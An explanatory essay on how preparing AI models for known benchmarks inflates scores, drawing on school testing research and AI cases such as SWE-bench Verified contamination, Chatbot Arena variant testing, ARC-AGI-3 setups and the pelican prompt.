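Transfer depends on what the developer does. Suppose the known case is a question: a train leaves at 3:40 and takes 85 minutes, so when does it arrive? A developer could prepare for it in five ways, listed here roughly from the least transfer to the most:

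1. The model memorises the answer, 5:05. It gains nothing elsewhere and may fail if the train leaves at 3:50.
2. The model practises near copies, with other times and other vehicles. It gets better at this one kind of question.
3. The model practises the whole type of task, such as thousands of varied questions about clocks, calendars and timetables. It still gets no better at reading contracts.
4. The developer adapts the test setup, for example by rewriting the instructions, allowing more time for reasoning or adding a calculator. The gain carries over to any task on which users have the same setup.
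5. The developer trains the model more broadly, so that it reads and calculates better. The gain carries over to most tasks that involve reading or calculating.

Practice on a type of task can change what a pass means. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain style with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second can follow a familiar pattern. A pass by the second model is good evidence that it can solve more problems of that style, but weak evidence that it can reason about unfamiliar ones.

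A new setup is the hardest to place in this order. One that only fits the answer format of a single benchmark has no effect on other tasks. It can still make the result more accurate if the model had been giving correct answers in a form that the scoring program rejected. Similarly, Koretz (2008) says in *Measuring Up* that young children who have never filled in a machine-read answer sheet should practise briefly before their first such test, because otherwise their scores will partly reflect confusion about the sheet.

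### Testing how far practice carries over

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured transfer directly. They used Olmo 3, a small model whose training data anyone can inspect. They split a benchmark in half and trained the model on copies of one half, with worked solutions by a stronger model. Some copies were exact, and others were near copies that posed the same underlying problem in different words or a different setting. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves and, as a control, on a different benchmark from a related field.

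The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, and MBPP, which tests writing short programs. The MuSR figures for near copies are averages over three ways of making the copies.

| Benchmark and training material | Practised half | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, near copies | +20.3 | +20.7 | +0.8 |
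| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, near copies | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the gains extended to the whole benchmark but no further, which Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization. The evidence that they went no further is weak, though, because the model scored only 28% on the control, where guessing would have given about 24%. A test that is far too hard for a model may not show a modest improvement.

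The MBPP results fit the expected order better. Only about a seventh of the gain from exact copies carried over to the other half, compared with about four-fifths of the smaller gain from near copies. Near copies also raised the control score, so practising for a benchmark can sometimes teach a skill useful outside it. But on a third benchmark, ZebraLogic, made up of logic puzzles, reworded copies barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves.

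Exact copies probably transferred so well on MuSR because they came with worked solutions. A model can learn a method from the reasoning, but little from a final answer beyond the answer itself.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can also raise a score without changing the model. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten cases, and its developer runs the set ten times and publishes only the best run. The published run will have 7.4 passes on average, while anyone who repeats the test once should expect five.

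The same thing happens when a developer builds ten equally good versions of a model and announces only the best score. The gain is luck, so none of it transfers to other cases. It shrinks quickly as the set grows. With 1,000 cases, the best of ten runs would average just over 52%. This is another reason to distrust a very small set, even if its cases are well chosen and no model has practised them.

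### Contamination, overfitting and Goodhart's law

People often use these three terms for the same worry, but each differs from preparation.

Contamination is the presence of test cases or their answers in a model's training data. It can be accidental, since developers collect enormous amounts of text and benchmark questions circulate online. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers had tried to filter out such copies and have since corrected the error. Developers can also prepare a model without contamination, by using their knowledge of the test tasks during training without using the test data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and don't consider it malpractice. A developer can therefore publish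 an inflated score even if no test question was in the training data.

Ordinary overfitting occurs when a model learns accidental details of its training examples and so does worse on new examples from the same source. Developers check for it by testing the model on examples held back from training. The model in the MuSR experiment would have passed this check, with 87.9% on the practised half and 87.3% on the other, even though it had shown no improvement outside the benchmark. The check also gets weaker with use. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that information about a test can reach a model through the evaluator when developers query the same held-back test repeatedly. Each time they keep the version that scored best, they fit the model a little more closely to those questions, even if it never trains on them.

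*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) states Goodhart's law as "once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Preparing models for known test cases is one way this happens, but the law as worded is too strong. If all models are prepared equally, the target is still a good measure of which one is better, and if the gains from preparation carry over fully to other cases, it is still a good measure of how good they are.

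Haupt and colleagues also explain why a laboratory might prepare narrowly. In their mathematical model, a laboratory divides its effort among several activities, giving more to those that add more to the published score relative to their cost. Suppose that one unit of practice on known cases adds four points to the score, one unit of broad training adds one point, and the costs of the two rise at the same rate. The laboratory will then put four times as much effort into practice as into broad training, even if broad training helps users far more.

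They then used small models to estimate the cheapest way to improve the result on each question in a set of common benchmarks. Broad training on large amounts of text was cheapest for only 14% of the questions. Training on examples of prompts with good answers was cheapest for half, and rewarding correct answers was cheapest for a third. A developer can easily aim either of these last two methods at a particular test, though both can also be used more broadly.

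### A vocabulary test of forty words

School testing had these problems long before AI did. In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, who helped develop standardised tests in the United States, warned that a widely used test would gradually become less correlated with what it was meant to measure, because teachers would start to treat good scores as the real goal. The example above shows the same effect, with the correlation falling from 0.89 to 0.67.

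Koretz told the blogger Eduwonkette (2008), in *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, that a test is like a political poll, because both use a small sample to learn about something much larger. A poll of 1,000 people can predict how millions will vote. But if a candidate found out which 1,000 people the pollster would call and sent a volunteer to each, the poll would no longer predict the election, however well the pollster had chosen the sample.

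His main example is a vocabulary test. A typical high school student knows about 11,000 root words, according to Education Week (2008), and a test might include 40. With well-chosen words, the test can compare students' vocabularies reasonably well. Now suppose someone teaches all 40 words to a student who knew half of them. The student's score doubles to 100%, but the 20 new words add less than 0.2% to a vocabulary of 11,000.

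Koretz distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. When teachers work more effectively, teach for more hours or work harder, students usually make real gains, at least up to a point. Cheating produces no real gains, while reallocation, alignment and coaching can produce real gains, score inflation or both.

Reallocation means shifting lessons towards what the test covers. It inflates scores if teachers neglect other material that matters. Koretz regards alignment, which means matching lessons and tests to official standards, as a form of reallocation. Coaching means teaching small details of the test itself. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) gives an example from New York, where four of five questions on scientific notation asked students to pick the largest of four numbers written with powers of ten. Students can learn to look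 for the largest exponent without knowing what an exponent is.

These two kinds of inflation affect different conclusions. The student who learned the 40 words does know them, so the score is wrong only as a guide to the other words. The coached student may not understand scientific notation, so the score could be wrong even about the topic the test covered. Similarly, an AI model that passes a known case may have learned to do that one task well, or it may have learned a trick that works only on that version of the task.

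### A district that changed its test

According to Koretz, the first study to measure score inflation was *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991). It covered third-graders in a large, poor urban district that used commercial multiple-choice tests. The district used one test, which the study called Test C, until 1986 and then switched to another, Test B. In 1990, the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 students in 36 schools.

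The district reported its results in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7, for example, is typical of a child seven months into third grade. The table gives the mathematics score of the median school:

| Year | Test | Who gave it | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | District | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | District | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | District | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C | Researchers | 3.83 |

On the old test, Test C, the students of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. The district's figures hid this decline because they showed scores falling when Test B replaced Test C and then recovering fully. Teachers had apparently replaced preparation for Test C with preparation for Test B. The results of about 750 students who took both tests in 1990 are consistent with this. In mathematics, the median student was at the 67th national percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C. The gap was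 13 percentile points in vocabulary but 4 in reading.

Students might have tried less hard on the researchers' test because it had no consequences for them. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with new questions in the same style. Scores were within one month and two percentile points of the district's own results, so low motivation can't explain much of the gap.

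Testers use audit variants, which are new cases of the same kind and difficulty as the known ones, to detect score inflation. The parallel form also served as a set of audit variants, but it revealed no inflation. The preparation carried over to new questions in the style of Test B but not to Test C, much as practice on half of MuSR carried over to the other half but apparently not to the control. Audit variants can therefore miss most of the inflation if they resemble the known cases too closely.

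The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B in other formats, such as open-ended questions. They used students from two other districts to adjust for its difficulty. The district's students still did worse on it than on Test B, by seven months in mathematics and three in reading.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the evidence is thin and that this study names neither the district nor the tests. The secrecy does prevent outsiders from checking the work. Koretz and colleagues explain that districts saw participation as politically risky, and that one of their main sites withdrew weeks before testing because it feared being identified. A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose at random which schools took which test, but not which schools prepared. Their comparisons show that good results on Test B did not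 carry over to other tests. It is reasonable to infer that preparation was the cause, since the same district had done better on Test C when that was the official test, but the comparisons don't prove it.

Koretz told Eduwonkette that he had long suspected score inflation was worst in low-achieving schools, because they face the most pressure to improve quickly. That pattern would do the most damage to rankings, and the same would be true if developers of weaker AI models prepared hardest. The 1991 study found almost no relation between the change in a school's Test C scores and its share of poor or minority students, though this was only a first look.

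### Kentucky's gains on two tests

In the early 1990s, Kentucky began rewarding or penalizing schools based on their scores on a new test. Students had to write out answers and carry out tasks instead of choosing from a list. State law required the test to follow the same framework as the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test. Schools had much less reason to prepare for the national test, so it was an unusually good check on the state test's results.

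Koretz (2015) summarises the results. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 77th, but had not risen at all on the national test. After three years, mathematics gains were about four times as large on the state test as on the national one. If the two tests measured the same thing, none of the reading gain and about 25% of the mathematics gain carried over to the national test. These shares could have been somewhat higher, because the tests differed in ways unrelated to preparation.

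Teachers' accounts support the explanation. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed teachers across Kentucky for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

Kentucky's reading scores on the national test rose later, from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, according to NCES, the federal education statistics agency. But the share of students excluded from the test because of a disability or limited English also grew, from 3.9% to 8.9%, so some of the rise may have come from testing fewer weak readers. Even if the whole rise was real, scores on the state's own test had risen years before the national scores did.

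### When a known case stays representative

People sometimes argue that a case stops being representative as soon as it is known. The argument needs four premises:

1. Developers gain something from a high result on the case.
2. They have a way to raise the result, because they know the case or can predict it closely.
3. The gain does not fully transfer to the rest of the population.
4. Developers prepare by different and unknown amounts, so nobody can correct for it.

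Publishing a case helps to make the second premise true, but it doesn't establish the other three.

A known case can stay useful for years if nobody gains by preparing for it. Koretz notes that when little depended on school tests, their narrow and predictable content did not seriously threaten their accuracy. But the incentive to prepare doesn't have to be money. Teachers in the 1991 district felt strong pressure to raise scores even though they didn't face the formal penalties that came later. A private person's favourite prompt may well create no such incentive, but leading AI benchmarks do, since they can "dominate the behavior of the entire field", as Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) puts it.

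Developers can also know a case but have no easy way to prepare for it. Everyone can read a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but a model can't memorise the answer until someone publishes a solution. Keeping the exact case secret protects it only if developers can't guess its form. New York's students had never seen that year's question about scientific notation, but their teachers could guess what it would look like.

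The third premise is false if the only practical way to pass the known cases is to get better at the whole population. It is also false if the known cases make up all of that population, or a large and varied part of it. Koretz cites a proposal by the economist Eric Hanushek to publish a very large bank of questions and give each student a random selection, so that students could prepare only by studying the entire subject. Some AI developers may be attempting something similar. Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that shallow gains don't matter if developers can bring every common task into the training data. They accept that this may work for common tasks, but reply that developers should say so if this is their approach, and that it may not be equivalent to handling unfamiliar tasks.

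If only the fourth premise is false, the scores are inflated but comparisons between them remain valid. Koretz acknowledges that uniform inflation would not bias a comparison between teachers. In the schools he and his colleagues studied, however, inflation varied systematically with the characteristics of students and schools.

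## How much preparation has changed AI test results

Koretz measured score inflation by giving students a second test that their teachers had not prepared them for. AI researchers can do the same with models, and can also run experiments that no school could, such as giving every model identical practice before a test or running one model twice with different software around it. The effects they have measured range from almost nothing to about 80 points, mainly because the studies changed different things.

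### Fresh copies of old tests

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. In its best-known test, a program must name the main object in a picture, choosing from 1,000 categories. Researchers competed on the same test pictures for years. For the 2019 paper *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, and 3 to 15 points lower on new pictures for a smaller test, CIFAR-10.

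Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and the pattern across models supports that explanation over score inflation. Each extra point a model scored on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If developers had been fitting their models to the old pictures, later models should have shown smaller gains on the new ones.

A year later, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained much of the difference. To match the difficulty of the old pictures, Recht's team had asked several people whether each new picture showed the object in its label, and recorded the share who said yes. With so few people per picture, some unclear pictures got a high share by chance. The pool of new candidates contained more unclear pictures than the old test did, so more of them got into the new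 test this way. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Preparation could account for at most those 3.6 points, and other differences between the two sets may account for some of them.

In 2024, Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues at the company Scale AI made a new version of GSM8K, a set of word problems in school mathematics. They had people write about 1,200 new problems, matched to the old ones on the number of steps and on how many people could solve them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reported that some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The losses were concentrated in certain families of models, while many of the strongest models lost little or nothing. Models more likely to generate the text of the old problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorised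 those problems, but the relationship was loose.

Scores on GSM8K varied so widely that a loss of 8 points would reorder only models with similar scores. The loss matters more to someone who wants to know how often a model fails. If a model scores 90% on the old problems and 82% on new ones, its failure rate rises from 10% to 18%.

Mathematics competitions provide new test problems every year. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which developers often use as a benchmark, has 30 across its two annual papers. In *MathArena*, published in 2025, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on new competitions soon after the problems came out. They found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, on which many models did better than expected from their results on the 2025 edition. But leading models also did well on harder competitions that were just as new, so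 a large part of their ability was real.

Comparing scores on only 30 problems a year reveals little about any single model. If a model's true pass rate is 80% on both editions, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is about 10 percentage points. The evidence comes from many models scoring lower on the 2025 edition. A harder set of problems that year could also produce that pattern, so researchers need human results to compare the difficulty of the two editions.

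### Giving every model the same practice

A fresh copy can't detect practice on a whole type of task, because that practice helps with the new questions too. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, who gave this practice the name "training on the test task", found another way to measure it. They took more than fifty openly available models and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later. To allow for size, they compared models trained with similar amounts of computation. In simplified form, they fitted

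$$\text{score} = f(C) + \theta N,$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation that went into training, $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and $\theta$ is the advantage of being newer.

Newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and about 17 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material for the task and tested it again, and the newer models no longer had a clear advantage. They had probably seen more multiple-choice questions and school mathematics during their original training, and the older models could learn as much from a little practice. The original gap therefore doesn't show that developers had learned to get more ability out of the same computation.

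On some benchmarks, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, so an ability can seem to appear suddenly. After the same practice on the task, smaller models began to improve as well. A score near chance may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions more than a lack of knowledge.

This experiment measures how good a model can become after practice, but most people use models as their developers released them. For those people, a newer model that has already practised school mathematics really is better at school mathematics. The 17 points are misleading only as evidence of better reasoning in general. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones, whose developers keep their training data private.

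### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the unrepaired code, and it passes if its repair satisfies automatic tests that it can't see. OpenAI selected the 500 bugs from a larger benchmark in 2024, after three software engineers reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark, which are faulty tests, which lower scores, and contamination, which raises them.

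The faulty tests make scores too low. OpenAI reviewed 138 bugs that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. Others checked for repairs to additional bugs that the description did not mention. These 82 bugs make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that repaired everything correctly but could not guess the unstated requirements would score about 84%, compared with the best published score of 80.9%.

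Contamination makes scores too high. The bugs, their repairs and the discussions about them are public, and developers train models on such material. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each bug. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or bug descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only one bug's identification number, produced details of the bug's description and repair, including the exact line of code that had changed.

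The two faults also make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original repair can meet requirements missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. These 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record's 6-point rise over the previous six months. They did not necessarily cause that rise, since earlier models may have solved many of them too.

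OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities". The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the company published striking examples of memorised repairs but didn't report how common they were or compare each model's score with its score on similar new bugs. Knowing a popular project's history also helps a programmer who works on it, so some of what the models memorised is useful. It would be much less useful on a company's private code, where a model has no earlier repair to remember.

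OpenAI recommended replacing it with a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models based on users' votes. A user types a prompt and picks the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Users keep writing new prompts, so nobody can memorise them in advance. In 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could still raise their ratings by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

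The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much picking the best-rated version could benefit from luck. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. If the ratings of 27 equally good versions varied around their true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied that developers who submit fewer versions are not treated unfairly, because every developer may submit as many as it likes. It also objected to the assumption that the versions are equally good. A basketball player with the best shooting record in the league is usually a better shooter than average, not just a lucky one. The objection is fair, because if the versions really differ and the company releases the one that did best, most of the gain may be real. The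 effect of luck also shrinks as new votes come in. If a version gets its first 3,000 votes in private testing and another 27,000 after release, 20 points gained by luck in the first group add only about 2 points to the overall score.

The reply works less well when the version people voted on isn't the version they can use. In April 2025, an experimental Llama 4 model that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on LMArena. When LMArena tested the version Meta had released, it ranked 32nd. The two were different models, so luck alone doesn't explain the 30-place gap, but anyone who chose the released model based on the published rank was badly misled.

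Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of preparing for the ranking as a whole. Companies whose models often appear there receive many of the users' prompts, which they can use for training. The researchers trained a small model on mixtures with more and more data from the site. Its win rate on a set of 500 prompts from the same source rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU did not improve. So the training helped with new prompts of the same kind but apparently not with academic questions. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, so they had an interest in the result. Their experiment still measured the effect directly, and the ranking's operator has no comparable experiment showing that the gains extend beyond such prompts.

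### One model with two setups

A model's setup can change its score as much as training does. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares how many actions a model needs with how many people need, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that the model solved 70% of the games.

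OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, in November 2026, with a setup adapted for its developer's models. On the standard setup, which treats all developers' models alike, it scored 70.3%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard scores for two of its rivals as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists much higher scores for all three:

| Model | Score in ARC Prize's results list | Score on the standard setup |
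|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

OpenAI had explained in July why its GPT-5.6 Sol model was doing badly on the games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI turned on two settings it also uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

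One argument for treating the higher score as more accurate is that these settings contain nothing about the games. François Chollet, who devised the test, accepts a version of this argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out software built to solve the benchmark but allows general settings open to every customer, as long as developers report the settings and the cost. If people use a model with its memory switched on, a test with the memory off will understate what it can do for them.

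ARC Prize's tests of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, support this. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapted setup, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. With the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. The adapted run also cost less at the highest level, about \$17,300 compared with \$26,100. If the better score had come from more computation, the adapted run would have cost more. It seems more likely that the standard setup prevented the model from using work it had already done.

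But the lower score is still informative. In the standard setup, the model has to decide for itself what to write down for later, and ARC Prize thinks a future system with human-level general ability should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Keeping good notes is a useful skill, and Fable 5.2 may be better at it than GPT-6.2 Astra. The standard setup also allows a comparison in which no company benefits from software made for its own models. ARC Prize therefore publishes both results and labels them.

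The gap of about 30 points is score inflation if someone uses the 100% to rank GPT-6.2 Astra against models that ran without such help, but not if they use it only to describe how well the model plays these games with OpenAI's software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that earlier model with a score of 99.9%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software ("harness" is another word for scaffold).

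Nobody has shown how far the gain carries over to other work. The settings would probably help with any long task in which a model must remember its earlier reasoning, and make no difference to a short question. They may do nothing for other weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that most users' feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, in part because it often misjudges what they want. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

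More elaborate software makes the result harder to interpret. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands setup. ARC Prize lists the model at 30.16%. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with software that let it write and run programs, and Astra built maze solvers and models of the games' rules. The people who set the human standard had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

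Readers comparing two setups can easily miss that they were tested on different questions. OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from ARC Prize's hidden ones, so the scores are not directly comparable. With the same official software, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the hidden ones. The public games may simply be easier, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had prepared for them. According to ARC Prize's account of the winning entries in its own competition, a contestant also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the official ranking.

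### Do hidden questions help?

If published questions invite preparation, keeping them secret should make a benchmark last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this effect in 60 text benchmarks. They studied saturation, the point at which the best models' scores are so close together that the benchmark can't separate them reliably. Their index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

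$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}},$$

where SE is an estimate of the standard error of that difference. An index near 1 means that the gap is tiny compared with the noise, and an index near 0 means that the test still separates the leaders clearly. They called 29 of the 60 benchmarks highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the noise. They replaced the number of questions with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth best scores 86%. Their method counts it as 20 questions and gives an index of 0.86, which is highly saturated. Using all 400 questions gives an index of only 0.05. When they recalculated with the full numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although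 the order of the benchmarks changed little. So the study is better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues found similar levels of saturation in public and private benchmarks, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show or rule out a large benefit from secrecy. If secrecy made no difference and each benchmark had a 48% chance of being saturated, there would be a 7% chance that none of the four was, so even that result would have been fairly weak evidence that secrecy works.

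Of benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the number of questions is used directly to calculate the index. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of the same age.

Keeping test questions secret may not be enough, because developers can still train a model on similar ones. ARC Prize withholds the tasks that decide its official scores and publishes others for practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) nevertheless warns of new forms of contamination. When the organisers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the colour code of ARC's task files, which was not in the prompt. Its training data had evidently included tasks in this format, even if it had not included the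 hidden ones.

Saturation can also come from real progress. If five models each repair 99% of all bugs, a fair test of bug repair will be saturated without any score inflation. Akhtar and colleagues make this point and call saturation neutral. They named ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had not become saturated, but by November 2026 ten entries in ARC Prize's list had each scored 98.5% on the first version. Two people who tried that version's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, so the leading models have probably reached the top of the scale.

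Progress on hidden tasks has been just as fast. Faisal reports that the best score on the fully private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's 2026 competition was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. On the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the tests that ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 70.3%, even without the adapted setup. Memorised answers can't explain such gains if the tasks stayed secret. But the scores alone can't show whether the systems became better at unfamiliar problems in general or their developers became better at preparing them for this kind of puzzle.

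### Whether rankings outlast scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who worked on the study of training on the test task, called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in an interview with Quanta Magazine. He has argued that benchmarks drove progress despite their faults because rankings of models can stay informative when the scores do not. Preparation and harder questions can change every model's score without changing how the models rank.

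The best evidence that models keep their order when the test changes comes from images. Models scored lower on the new ImageNet photographs, but their order stayed largely the same. For *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt built a collection as large as ImageNet, but with very different categories and a different way of gathering the pictures. They then took the main kinds of model from the ImageNet years and trained them from scratch on the new collection. The models ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracy was different.

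Those image models had all learned from the same training pictures, so their developers could prepare them only in limited and similar ways. The developers of language models each choose their own training data, and Hardt's own research shows that this can change rankings as well as scores. The newer models' 17-point lead on GSM8K disappeared once every model had been prepared for the test. In their work on preparing all models equally, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Before this preparation, different benchmarks often ranked the models differently, even when they were meant to measure similar skills. The rankings agreed much more after each model had trained for each benchmark. This supports Hardt's view when models are equally prepared, but counts against trusting rankings of models as they are released.

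The order of ARC-AGI-3's leaders is even less stable. GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.2 in one column of the table above and 11 points behind it in the other. But both models are far ahead of GPT-5.5 on either setup, so the ranking still distinguishes models that differ a lot.

A rough calculation shows that differences in preparation distort rankings more when models are close in ability. Suppose preparation adds a different amount to each model's score, with a standard deviation of 3 points, unrelated to the model's true ability. If two models' true abilities differ by 20 points, the test will almost never rank them wrongly. If they differ by 2 points, it will rank the better one first only about 68% of the time. A company can therefore rely on the ranking to tell whether this year's models are better than those of three years ago, but it would be nearly useless for choosing between this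 month's two best.

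## Single prompts and public bets as tests of AI progress

The smallest tests in common use have only a few cases, sometimes just one. People choose the cases by taste, publish them and keep using them for years, so the tests have the weaknesses of both small sets and publicly known ones. Two such tests are unusually well documented. One is a drawing prompt that a programmer has given to new language models since 2024, and the other is a set of five picture descriptions used to settle a three-year bet.

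### How a pelican became a test

In October 2024, the programmer Simon Willison asked 16 language models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" (*Pelicans on a bicycle*, 2024). SVG files describe a picture as text, for example as an instruction to draw a circle of a given size at a given point. A language model can therefore draw by writing, usually without seeing the result. Willison likes pelicans, and he was fairly sure that the training data contained no such file to copy. One early bicycle was two circles joined by a triangle.

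The prompt takes seconds to run and anyone can judge the result, which helps when new models come out so often. In a 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison counted 30 significant releases in six months. In *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark*, Mehta (2026) describes seeing the same five demonstrations everywhere, including the pelican, within an hour of OpenAI releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

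Willison describes the test as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models. But he also made a serious observation in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican...* (2026) that, for the most part, models that drew better pelicans had been more useful in general. If that is right, the pelican is a bellwether case for a model's general usefulness.

As with benchmark scores, some of this correlation comes from general improvement over time. Comparing models released on the same day removes that trend, and in one such comparison the pelican test seems to have ranked the models wrongly. On 16 April 2026, a Qwen model small enough to run on Willison's laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong twice. Willison very much doubted that the laptop model was more useful. He had not measured this, but few users would disagree. A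 month later, in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), he wrote that the pelican had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

### Would a cheating laboratory get caught?

Readers often ask Willison how he knows that laboratories don't train their models for his prompt. His main answer, in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), is that they would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and much worse results would show that the laboratory had trained for his prompt.

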